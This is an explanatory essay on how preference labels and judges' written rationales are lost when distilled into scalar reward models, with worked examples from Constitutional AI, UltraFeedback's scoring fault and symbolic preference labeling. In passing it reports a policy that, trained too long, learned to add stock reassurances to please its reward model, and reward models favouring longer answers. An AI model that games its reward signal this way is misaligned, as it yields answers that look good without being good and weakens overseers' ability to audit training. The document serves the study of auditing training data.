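# Loss of the audit trail when preference labels are distilled into scalar reward models

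## Preference labels, reward models and what an audit trail records

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI assistant on comparisons between answers. Developers use it for tasks that have no test of correctness, such as writing a story or consoling someone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that comparisons work because, for both people and models, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Developers therefore collect judgements on pairs of answers, fit a second model to those judgements, and use it to score what the assistant writes during later training. The judges often explain their choices in writing, but the most common kind of scoring model is trained only on the choices, which makes it hard to establish afterwards what the assistant was rewarded for.

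### From a comparison to a reward

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes two responses to a user who asks for a comforting message to a friend who has lost his job. Response A expresses sympathy, acknowledges how hard the moment must be and offers to meet for coffee. Response B is breezier and says that the company didn't deserve him, everything happens for a reason and he shouldn't stress too much. In a comment printed with the pair, a person faults B for playing down the friend's pain and lacking real empathy.

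A judge who shares that view prefers A. The record that A beat B on this prompt is a *preference label*. Some labels include a probability, such as 0.8 that A is the better response. The comment is a *rationale*, the reason a human or AI judge writes down for a preference label.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons. At least three annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), and each wrote 10 to 50 words of justification. The team kept the three scores that agreed best, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. Each label therefore condenses several people's judgements before any model is trained, and those people may have had different reasons.

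The judge can also be a language model. In AI feedback, developers show a model the prompt, both responses and a written principle, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful response, and use the model's answer as the label, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues did in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Anyone can read the principle, but the model might not write down how it applied the principle to a particular pair.

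No judge could keep up with all the responses an assistant writes in training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for the judge. *RRC* (2026), a paper on using reward models in reinforcement learning, sorts the mainstream designs into discriminative and generative ones. A discriminative model, better known as a *scalar reward model*, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, with no text. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a score. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes an assessment of one or more responses, called a *critique*, from which developers extract a score or verdict. Writing the critique takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA put the computation for a single judgement at more than a hundred times that of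 a scalar model, so they consider generative models much less practical for RLHF.

The assistant in training is the *policy*. During *policy optimization*, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards those with higher reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

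Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ generates, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that response. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include this penalty partly because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on.

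Training against a reward model can change an assistant a great deal. NVIDIA's policy wrote four responses to each training prompt, and the company's English-language reward model scored them. The annotators never saw these responses. After training on these scores, the policy's result on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, by making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The reward is implicit in the policy and depends on how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the starting model.

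### How verdicts become numbers

A label records only which response won, and perhaps how clearly. Getting from there to a reward takes an assumption about how rewards and preferences relate, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Under this model, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

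$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. A reward of 2.1 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

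Training runs the formula in reverse. The labels are known and the rewards are not, so the training algorithm looks for rewards that make the labels probable. For each pair it computes a loss,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\mathrm{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{rejected}})\big)$$

and adjusts the reward model to bring the average down. Take the messages to the friend. If the model starts out giving A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 1.2, it puts the chance of the judge's actual choice at 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the two rewards, the chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

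The loss contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, but no term for the rationale. It often omits the strength of the preference too, because the most common practice, according to Lambert, is to reduce graded judgements to "chosen" and "rejected". For Llama 2, Meta used the strength to set a margin by which the preferred response's score had to exceed the rejected one's, but it dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

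The way the scalar reward is constructed leaves open what it measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the reward stands for whatever aspects of a response the judges were using on the sampled pairs, and calls the reward model a proxy. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, lists some candidates, all of which are combined in the one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator was working in.

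### What an audit trail records

An *audit trail* is a record that lets a later reader trace each reward to the judgement, criteria and reasons behind it. A complete one answers four questions:

1. What did the judge assess?
2. Which criteria did the judge apply?
3. What reason did the judge give?
4. How did the judgement become the number that training used?

For the messages to the friend, the first three questions are easy to answer. The judge assessed two short texts. The criteria would be in the annotators' instructions, which at NVIDIA put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. The judge's reason is the comment about empathy. The fourth answer is longer because it must cover the averaging of scores, the loss, the trained reward model, and the reward that model later gave to a new message the policy wrote.

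*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) shows how fully a developer can record the steps that lead to a preference label. In its method, a language model only fills in a fixed form about each prompt and response, which records, for example, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Written rules then turn the form into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts decides which response wins. Anyone with the stored forms, the rules and the ranking can recompute the label without calling the language model again. Lyu and Rahmani caution that if the model misread the request when it filled in the form, the rules will reproduce the wrong label every time.

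*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends logging every response the policy produces in training, along with the separate components of its reward and flags for notable behaviour. According to the guide, a reward alone "hides how it was earned". A full log also lets developers investigate new questions about old training runs.

The two halves of the trail need different checks. A *label audit* checks the preference labels and rationales in the training data. A *reward audit* checks the scores that the trained reward model gives, including scores for responses nobody labelled. To audit the label on the friend's message, an auditor would read both responses and the comment, and ask whether the comment is fair and supports the verdict. To audit the reward, the auditor would write new messages, perhaps response A cut to half its length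 or response B with an offer of coffee added, and see how the score changes.

NVIDIA's results give a reason to want both the annotation guidelines and tests of the reward model. The company told annotators in its guidelines that length should, in most cases, have no direct effect on their ranking, and that they should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses. Wang and colleagues then tested the reward models on RM-Bench, a public set of better and worse responses to the same prompts. When both responses were concise, the English-language model scored the better one higher in 84.6% of cases. When the worse response was replaced with a longer version, the figure fell to 59.8%, a drop that a reader of the guidelines would not have predicted.

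Someone reading the rationales might have had some warning, because 31% of those in the dataset contain words about length or detail. Part of the preference for longer answers may therefore already have been in the labels, and the test alone can't separate that part from whatever the reward model picked up in training.

### The case for and against worrying

The central claim about the lost audit trail is that a scalar reward model preserves judges' verdicts but not their reasons, so auditing the labels does not show what later training rewards. The messages to the friend are a small example. The judge chose response A for its empathy, but A is also longer, at some 60 words against fewer than 50, and has no exclamation marks where B has two. A reward model that gave higher scores for length, or for fewer exclamation marks, would fit this label exactly as well as one that gave them for empathy.

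The judges' rationales can remain in the dataset, and auditors can learn a lot from them about the judges. The reward model may also have learned what the judges had in mind. Thousands of further pairs, including some with short empathetic messages and long callous ones, will rule out many wrong explanations of what it learned, but the label audit can't show which explanations remain.

Scale makes this worse, because nobody can read a large dataset and work out its combined effect. Bai and colleagues raised this problem about the tens of thousands of labels typical of RLHF, even when developers publish them. Outsiders can rarely even try with commercial models, and Lambert describes the link from training data to model behaviour as largely unaudited.

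One strong reply is that a scalar reward model can be tested directly. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, points out that anyone who has the model can write a pair of texts on almost any question and see which scores higher, without asking for an explanation. The other strong reply is that written reasons may not be the real ones, and may be poor even when the verdict is right. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found that 20 to 30% of the correct verdicts from generative reward models came with flawed critiques.

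## Tracing a written reason from the judge to the reward

The problem of the missing rationale goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. In the company's earlier work, a crowdworker read two responses and marked the better one, so the label was the only record of the judgment. Constitutional AI kept human judges for helpfulness but used a language model to judge harmlessness, and the model could write out an argument before choosing. Bai and colleagues left the later stages of RLHF unchanged, and those stages had no way to use a written argument.

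### Writing the rationale

Labelling starts with a red-team prompt, which is meant to provoke a harmful answer. The assistant writes two responses to it. In an example from the appendix of Bai and colleagues' paper, a user asks for the weakest points in the human anatomy. Response A lists the eyes, throat, solar plexus, knees and groin, and describes how to strike each. Response B lists the same five and explains that they are protected by less muscle and tissue. Bai and colleagues wrote this pair by hand as one of several worked examples placed before each request to the judge, but any pair the judge labelled would have gone through the same steps.

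Next, the pipeline draws one of 16 principles at random. Most are instructions to choose the less harmful response, but their emphasis differs. One favors the more family-friendly response, another discourages preachy ones, and a third favors the response that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. The draw can therefore affect which response the judge prefers. Bai and colleagues found that varying the principle made the reward model more robust than using the same one for every label.

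The judge, called the feedback model, receives the conversation, the principle and both responses, and is asked to think step by step. It then writes a rationale. For the anatomy question, the rationale explains what "honest", "harmless" and "helpful" require, and picks B because it gives the facts without needless detail about attacking someone. At this point, a reader could use the audit trail to find out what the judge assessed, which criterion it was given and what reason it gave.

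However, the reason and the criterion may not match. The pipeline also inserts a random principle into each worked example, while the handwritten rationale below it stays the same. The anatomy rationale discusses honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness even when the principle above it is about being family-friendly. In another example, the rationale for choosing one outline of an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire over another is that it follows the user's formatting instructions, but none of the 16 principles mentions formatting. The feedback model was imitating rationales that didn't always apply the principle they came with. An auditor with the full record would have to check whether each reason applies its principle.

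Bai and colleagues also ran a variant without step-by-step reasoning. The request ends with the words "The answer is:", and the label comes from the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next words. The feedback model never wrote a reason in this variant, so an auditor could find at most the principle, the two responses and a number.

### Turning the rationale into a target

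Both variants produce a probability that one response is better, which becomes the reward model's target. Without step-by-step reasoning, the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues got much better results from using these probabilities as targets than from rounding them to 0 or 1.

Writing a rationale first makes the feedback model's probabilities poorly calibrated. The model has usually named the winner in its rationale before it answers, so the probability comes out near 0 or 1 even when the call is close. Bai and colleagues could have sampled several rationales for each pair and averaged the probabilities, as they did with five samples in a separate test of the model's accuracy. For the labels, they instead clamped the probabilities, replacing any above 0.60 with 0.60 and any below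 0.40 with 0.40. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping to between 0.20 and 0.80 improved results slightly, and the narrower range improved them further.

The effect on the reward is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the target probability for the winning response and $d$ its reward minus the loser's. The usual loss for a target of this kind is

$$L = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = \sigma(d) - p$$

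When $p = 1$, this is the loss for a plain win. The gradient, on the right, determines how strongly a training step pushes the two rewards apart. It is zero when $\sigma(d) = p$, or equivalently when $d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the rewards start equal, $\sigma(d)$ is 0.5 and the gradient has size $p - 0.5$.

| Target for the winner | Reward difference that fits it | Size of gradient from equal rewards |
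|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (unclamped) | ln(99) = 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 (clamped at 20–80%) | ln(4) = 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 (clamped at 40–60%) | ln(1.5) = 0.405 | 0.10 |

A verdict of 0.99 trains the reward model toward a gap of 4.60 between the two responses' scores. After clamping, the target gap is 0.405, less than a tenth as large, and the initial gradient is about a fifth as strong.

Suppose the feedback model rejects one response because it would help someone do serious harm, and rejects another, in a different pair, because its tone is rude. If it is confident both times, both winners get a target of 0.60. A reader could tell from the rationales, but not from the targets, that one fault was grave and the other minor. The appendix has a similar contrast. In the rationale about the Roman Empire, the choice is based on formatting. In another, about drugs used to spike drinks, the preferred response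 is the one that points out that this is illegal.

Under clamping, the size of a reward difference mostly reflects how consistently a fault loses. Suppose rudeness loses every comparison in which it is the only difference, while a serious harm loses only three quarters of the time because the judge sometimes misses it. The average target is 0.60 against rudeness and 0.55 against the harm, which correspond to reward differences of 0.405 and 0.20. The reward model would then penalize rudeness about twice as heavily as the harm. Enough comparisons between rude and dangerous responses could correct the order, but the target for each would still correspond to a difference of no more than 0.405.

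The rationale can influence the label by changing which response wins. On a test of 438 comparisons, step-by-step reasoning made the larger models significantly better at picking the right response. The assistant that Bai and colleagues trained on the resulting labels was also slightly more harmless, and slightly less helpful, than the one trained without rationales. But the rationale affects the label only through the verdict. The probabilities were nearly always extreme before clamping, so nearly every label became either 0.40 or 0.60. Labels from the variant that wrote no reasons preserved more information about how close each comparison was.

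### From labelled pairs to unlabelled responses

The reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model, trains on the prompt, the two responses and the target, but not on the principle or the rationale.

The pipeline made one AI-labelled harmlessness comparison for each of 182,831 red-team prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts and a language model had written the rest. Bai and colleagues added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on the mixture, so its scalar score combines the judgements of crowdworkers with those of a language model.

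The clamp may also have affected the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. If the human verdicts were entered as plain wins, as is usual, each began with a gradient of 0.5, five times that of a clamped AI label. The relative weight of the two goals would then depend partly on a technical setting that nobody could learn about from a rationale.

Policy optimization used the prompts from both sets, plus 491,142 red-team prompts and 474,300 helpfulness prompts that a model had generated. These additional prompts, three quarters of the total, had no labels. The policy also wrote new responses to the older prompts, and the reward model scored them without any judge comparing them. When training went on too long, the policy started adding stock reassurances to its answers, and an auditor looking for the reason would have found no rationale attached to the rewards for those answers.

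One of the main claims in Bai and colleagues' paper is that step-by-step reasoning can make AI decisions more transparent, and one of their stated aims was to make those decisions "explicit during training". The claim is fair for the labelling stage, since anyone who saved the feedback model's output could read its argument for each verdict. It isn't for policy optimization, where the decisions are the reward model's scores and come with no argument. As Bai and colleagues describe it, the public repository that accompanies the paper contains principles, worked examples and sample responses. They don't mention the rationales behind the labels.

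"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" warns that handing supervision to AI means automating decisions further and "quite possibly obscuring" them, and it offers step-by-step reasoning as a remedy. It also describes natural language feedback as more transparent than a large set of preference labels, but leaves the study of how well such feedback works to future work.

### The case that little was lost

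Dropping the rationales would matter less if they were poor to begin with, and the paper has evidence of this from a separate stage. Before any reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues had an assistant answer red-team prompts, criticize its own answer under a principle and revise it. They did this four times per prompt, producing more than 730,000 revisions, then trained a fresh model on the prompts and revisions, without the criticisms.

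"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that criticisms written by its largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. One printed example begins with a question about stealing from a grocery store. The second revision tells the user that stealing is "unethical and illegal". The criticism that follows is that the assistant should also have pointed out that theft is illegal, which the revision had already done. The next criticism is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the conversation suggests that the user is a child. The final revision then leaves out any mention of the law.

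Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a criticism first. They scored the results with a reward model trained on human harmlessness labels. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a criticism first, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. If a large model revises about as well without a written criticism, the criticism probably has little effect on the revision, and an auditor who relied on it could be misled about why the answer changed.

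This is good evidence against treating a rationale as a faithful account of a decision, but weaker evidence that the rationales were not worth saving. The experiment measured how harmless the revisions were, whereas an auditor would want to know, for example, whether the model had misread the answer. The grocery store criticisms reveal that kind of mistake, which someone who saw only the revisions would probably miss. Bai and colleagues kept the criticism step for their main results, partly because it might offer more insight into the model's reasoning.

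The finding also comes from a different task, in which the assistant criticized one answer to improve it rather than choosing between two. The same kind of assistant wrote the rationales for the labels, so similar errors are likely, but Bai and colleagues do not report examining those rationales in a comparable way.

### What later pipelines do with the reasons

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, repeated the pattern in 2025 but required more of the judge. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the judge had to write its own answer to the prompt, compare both responses with it, correct their mistakes and explain its reasoning before choosing one of five verdicts. DeepSeek ran this four times for each pair, randomizing the order of the responses, and averaged the verdicts. It kept the 66,000 pairs whose scores differed clearly enough and trained a scalar reward model on them. Each label therefore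 had four explanations behind it, possibly with four different reasons, but the reward model received none of them.

*Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers had a judge score responses without a written reason. They gave the judge the full text of a charter with 11 articles and asked how well a response adhered to it. The score is an average of the numbers 1 to 9, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each. This is close to the variant of Constitutional AI without step-by-step reasoning. Anyone can read the charter, but a score of 4 doesn't show which article the response fell short of.

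More recent pipelines generate a written critique when they assign the reward, so even responses that no one labelled come with one. In early 2025, NVIDIA's researchers considered generative reward models much less practical for RLHF, but the company was using one by the end of that year. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the reward model works through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, the company replaced scalar reward models with a generative one guided by rubrics, which are written lists of criteria.

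DeepSeek's account of its reward model does not mention storing those critiques, so auditors may not be able to read them later. The policy and the judge are the same network in this pipeline, so training the policy also changes the judge. To regenerate a critique, an auditor would need the exact version of the network that wrote it, and even that version might write something different.

Averaging scores can also lose information after the critique is written. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes NVIDIA's newer pipeline, in which the reward model compares every response with a fixed response from another company's model, and the reward is the mean of its scores on separate rubrics. A response that scored 5 and 1 on two rubrics would get the same mean as one that scored 3 on both. To save computation, NVIDIA also penalized long reasoning when it trained this reward model, which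 leaves less text for an auditor to read. In describing the training, NVIDIA does not say what happens to that text.

A research method from September 2026 keeps the separate scores in the reward itself. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in experiments. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. Facilitating a harmful act and giving excessively harsh feedback are separate criteria with their own weights, so a reader could still tell apart the two faults that clamping made indistinguishable. In a test with gender-biased labels, standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the weighted criteria passed on much less of it.

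Gaebler and colleagues tested the method on three fairly small models and trained each on its highest-scoring responses instead of running full reinforcement learning. The scores also come without explanations, so an auditor can see that a response lost points for harshness but not which sentence the judge found harsh.

The clearest case of developers keeping rationales is in the data that feeds these pipelines. Wang and colleagues collected annotators' justifications at NVIDIA, and other researchers have since used them. *RightDiff* (2026) uses this data to train a generative reward model and compares the model's reasoning with the annotators' on the validation set. For training, another model writes a new analysis of each pair, and the researchers discard any analysis that contradicts the label or misquotes a response. *EnGRICH* (2026) takes criteria from human critiques and applies them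 to comparisons that have only a verdict, which is possible only because someone kept the critiques.

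## Checking the labels while their reasons are still attached

If a dataset still contains the judges' reasons, an auditor can check the labels against them before anyone trains a reward model. A label audit has four steps:

1. Sample pairs to read, some at random and some because they look suspicious.
2. Compare each rationale with the verdict.
3. Recompute the verdict where possible, from the scores or rules behind it.
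4. Find out which separate judgements the developers merged into the label.

### Choosing which pairs to read

A random sample gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong, but a small one can easily miss a fault. If 3% of the labels share a fault, a random sample of 20 pairs has a 46% chance of including at least one. A sample of 100 has a 95% chance, but the auditor still has to recognize the fault on sight.

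It helps to sample each part of the dataset separately. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an audit in which the researchers read 20 legal cases from each of three slices of their data. In one slice, 19 of the 20 labels were right. In another, about a fifth were wrong, for reasons such as confusion over whose motion the court was deciding. In the last, five of the 20 cases included a block of facts that wasn't in the original document, and four of those five had a positive label. A model could have learned to predict the outcome from the invented text. The researchers removed 2,639 similar rows, 5% of the total.

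Auditors can also start with the pairs whose labels are most likely to be wrong. *RankJudge* (2026) describes a method for generating pairs of conversations in which one conversation contains a planned flaw. Its annotators began with the pairs that nearly all AI judges got wrong or that split the judges evenly. They checked whether the planned flaw appeared in the text and matched its declared category, then marked the label as clean, ambiguous or noise. This finds bad labels quickly, but the error rate among these pairs doesn't show the rate in the whole dataset.

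Often the auditor has only texts and verdicts. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, used manual and automated checks to audit Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of human comparisons. When the reasons are written down, an auditor can also look for verdicts that contradict them.

### The UltraFeedback scoring fault

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset of judgements by GPT-4. It contains 63,967 prompts, each with four responses from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 assessed the responses in two ways. It read all four responses to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written rationales. It also read each response on its own, wrote a critique with suggestions for improvement, and gave an overall score out of 10.

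Many developers train on a simplified version with one pair per prompt. The response with the highest overall score becomes "chosen", and a random pick from the other three becomes "rejected" (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM*, 2025). Hugging Face trained its Zephyr model on labels derived from the overall scores.

In 2023 Argilla, a data annotation company, was preparing to train its own model on UltraFeedback. Its staff sorted the chosen responses by score and noticed that some of the highest-scoring ones were bad. When they displayed the critiques beside the scores, they found highly negative critiques of responses scored 10. In one, GPT-4 had told the assistant that it was supposed to act as a customer service chatbot for the bank Wells Fargo but had "provided no output".

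The explanation comes from dvsrepo (2023), in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, an issue that Argilla's developers used to coordinate the repair. Responses that had earned the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with a high one, such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5. These numbers would fit multiplying 1, 0.8 and 0.75 by ten, and dvsrepo suggested dividing the affected scores by 10. The issue doesn't identify the faulty code, but it places the error somewhere between the score GPT-4 gave and the score in the dataset.

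To find more cases, the developers ran the critiques through a sentiment classifier, a small model that rates text as positive or negative. About 1,800 records had a score of 10 but a negative critique. The classifier made mistakes. It rated the Wells Fargo critique 99% positive, perhaps because most of it is polite advice. Argilla put the number of problem examples at about 2,000.

The fault also appeared in the classifier's aggregate results. Across 62,670 records, higher scores went with more positive critiques, as they should, with a correlation of 0.35. But among the 9,964 records with the highest scores, the correlation was −0.60, so higher scores tended to go with more negative critiques.

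The fault did the most damage in the simplified version. Suppose GPT-4 scored four responses 8, 7, 6 and 1, and the dataset recorded the 1 as a 10. The worst response becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. All three are better than the chosen response, so the label is backwards in every case.

A reader with only the binary labels would have had no scores to sort by and no critiques to search. Such a reader might come across an empty chosen response and suspect a mistake, but couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had misjudged it, someone had swapped the two responses, or a score was garbled. According to *iREPO* (2024), records in one simplified version do include the two responses' scores. Those would have helped with sorting, but a 10 for an empty response would still look like the judge's mistake. The critique showed that GPT-4 had noticed the problem.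 This matters for the repair because an auditor can correct a garbled score from the record, but would have to label the data again if the judge were unreliable.

While working on the fault, Argilla stopped using the overall scores and ranked responses by the mean of their four aspect ratings. The chosen response changed in about half of cases. The fault affected 2,000 records, about 3% of the dataset, so it can explain only a small part of this. Most of the changes must have come from replacing one set of GPT-4's judgements with another. Argilla called it an open question which set would work better after the repair.

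Argilla then trained its model, Notus, with the same recipe as Zephyr but with the new labels. Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, and Zephyr won 90.6%. On MT-Bench, another benchmark, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. It would be hard to tell from these results alone that half the chosen responses were different. In an update to the description of Notus, dvilasuero adds that a team at Hugging Face ran its own experiment to validate the new way of making labels.

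Cui and colleagues had also compared the two sets of judgements. On four collections of human preferences, a reward model trained with the aspect ratings picked the preferred response 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% for one trained with the overall scores. The gap was widest on a set of web-research answers, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. They suggest that rating each aspect separately is more precise, or that seeing all four responses at once kept GPT-4's standards consistent. The scoring fault could also explain the gap, if it was already in the scores they trained on.

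### Recomputing a verdict and finding what went into it

A label calculated from stored ratings is easy to recompute. Suppose GPT-4 rates response A 5 for instruction-following, 5 for helpfulness, 3 for honesty and 2 for truthfulness, and gives response B 4, 3, 4 and 5. The developers' formula averages all four ratings, so B is correctly labeled the winner, by 4.0 to 3.75. If they had averaged only instruction-following and helpfulness, A would have won by 5.0 to 3.5. The result therefore depends on how much truthfulness counts.

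When the original ratings are missing, an auditor can have another judge rate both responses again. A tutorial from Argilla shows how to do this and mark each label as unchanged, swapped or tied. Its code also marks a pair as tied when the new ratings are missing, so an auditor should count those pairs separately.

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five public datasets, using an independent reward model as the second judge. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a dataset of computer code, where errors are easier to spot. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some labels may be arbitrary because the two responses are nearly identical. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also estimates the share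 of wrong labels in public datasets, at anywhere from very low to nearly 50%.

These percentages should be read with care, because the second judge may be wrong rather than the label. The reward model in Djuhera and colleagues' study is itself scalar, so its disagreements come without reasons. The pairs it flags are more useful as a list to read than as a count of errors.

A second judge may also disagree because it has different criteria. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three scorers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The third scorer, the part of one of those models that rates safety, agreed on only 45.2%. If safety were unrelated to the labels, agreement would be about 50%, and a result at least this far from 50% in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

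The study interprets this result as the labels favoring helpfulness over safety where the two conflict. The result is consistent with that, but 45.2% is only a little below half, so for most pairs the safety scorer's preference is close to unrelated to the label. Many of the prompts probably raise no safety issue, since about half of UltraFeedback is requests for information.

GPT-4 rated four aspects of each response, and safety was not among them. An auditor could learn from the rationales how truthfulness and helpfulness were traded off, but would have to check the list of aspects to notice the omission.

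### A label that anyone can recompute

Users can average UltraFeedback's scores again, but they can't recompute the judgement that produced a particular score. Lyu and Rahmani tried to make an earlier step recomputable with *Symbolic Preference Labeling*, which combines a filled-in form with written rules.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fills in the form, which has ten attributes. Six describe the prompt. One of these is its topic, and the other five record whether the user mentions learning or research, refers to a specific historical event, wants fiction, asks for a specific method, and asks for step-by-step instructions. The remaining four attributes record whether the response refuses, gives substantive information, includes warnings, and points to resources such as a crisis line.

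The model describes each prompt once, without seeing any response, and every response to that prompt shares the description. In an earlier version, the model saw a response while describing the prompt, and for 291 of 481 pairs it described the same prompt differently depending on the response. An auditor who saw only the verdicts could not have discovered these differences.

Eight rules then assign one of five verdicts, ranked from 4 (best) to 0. In the table, "framed" means the user mentions learning, history or fiction, and "how-to" means the user asks for a method or steps.

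| Topic | Request | Response | Verdict and rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Any | Substantive | Helpful compliance (4) |
| Benign | Any | Refusal | Unjustified refusal (1) |
| Sensitive | Framed, not how-to | Substantive | Helpful compliance (4) |
| Sensitive | Framed, not how-to | Refusal | Unjustified refusal (1) |
| Sensitive | How-to | Refusal | Justified refusal (3) |
| Sensitive | How-to | Substantive | Harmful compliance (0) |
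| Self-harm | Any except framed, not how-to | Refusal with resources | Justified refusal (3) |
| Any | Any | Neither refusal nor substantive | Partial compliance (2) |

The response with the higher-ranked verdict wins. If the verdicts tie, or no rule applies to one of the responses, the pair gets no label. Lyu and Rahmani used a logic solver to confirm that rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same form. Of the 5,120 possible ways to fill in the form, 476 match no rule. Of the 481 pairs, 11 were ties and five included a response that no rule covered, which left 465 labels. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 from the stored forms.

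In the first of these pairs, a user asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. Response A discusses the contrast, and response B declines to analyze advertising for legal services. The form labels the topic benign, A substantive, and B a refusal. A therefore counts as helpful compliance (rank 4) and B as an unjustified refusal (rank 1), so A is preferred.

An auditor can change an entry in the form and see whether the preferred response changes. The form marks this prompt as historical, so if the topic were sensitive, both verdicts would stay the same and A would still win. If the form also recorded a request for a specific method, A would become harmful compliance, B would become a justified refusal, and B would win. Someone who objects to the label can therefore say whether the problem is an entry in the form, a rule or the ranking.

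### Reproducible labels and correct labels

Recomputing a label doesn't establish that the form is accurate. Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's descriptions of 200 prompts with those of six human raters. The model produced a valid form for 192 prompts. All eight failures were among the 22 prompts classed as both harmful and about self-harm. In those cases, the model declined to discuss self-harm and encouraged the user to seek help, which may be a good reply to a person in distress but leaves the form empty. The model therefore failed on 36% of the prompts in one of the most sensitive groups, although it succeeded on 96% overall.

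On the valid forms, the model agreed with the most common human answer 100% of the time for fiction, 97% for history and 94% for specific methods. Agreement was between 76% and 79% for topic, learning or research, and step-by-step instructions. The topic figure is partly an artifact, because 30 of the 40 mismatches involved categories that the raters couldn't choose. The instructions figure is harder to excuse, because the model found a request for steps in 43 prompts where the raters did not, and never missed one that they found. Nobody checked the four entries about the response against human judgements.

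Some errors don't affect the label. When Lyu and Rahmani removed the request for steps from prompts that had one, only two of 109 labels reversed, mostly because the same prompts also asked for a specific method. Changing a benign topic to a sensitive one reversed 133 of 282 labels. They also had two other language models describe the prompts, and 409 of the 465 labels stayed the same with one model and 396 with the other. These tests measure how sensitive the labels are to the form, but they can't show which version of a label is right.

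A label can be wrong even when every entry in its record is accurate. Suppose a user asks for step-by-step advice on supporting a friend who self-harms. This is a how-to request about self-harm, a topic the instructions define to include coping and seeking help. The rules therefore classify a kind, practical answer as harmful compliance because it is substantive, while a refusal counts as justified and wins. Anyone could reproduce this label exactly, but most people would reject it. The record makes it easy to trace the mistake to the rules, which don't distinguish a request for help from a request for a way to cause harm. Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether auditors with such records actually find more errors.

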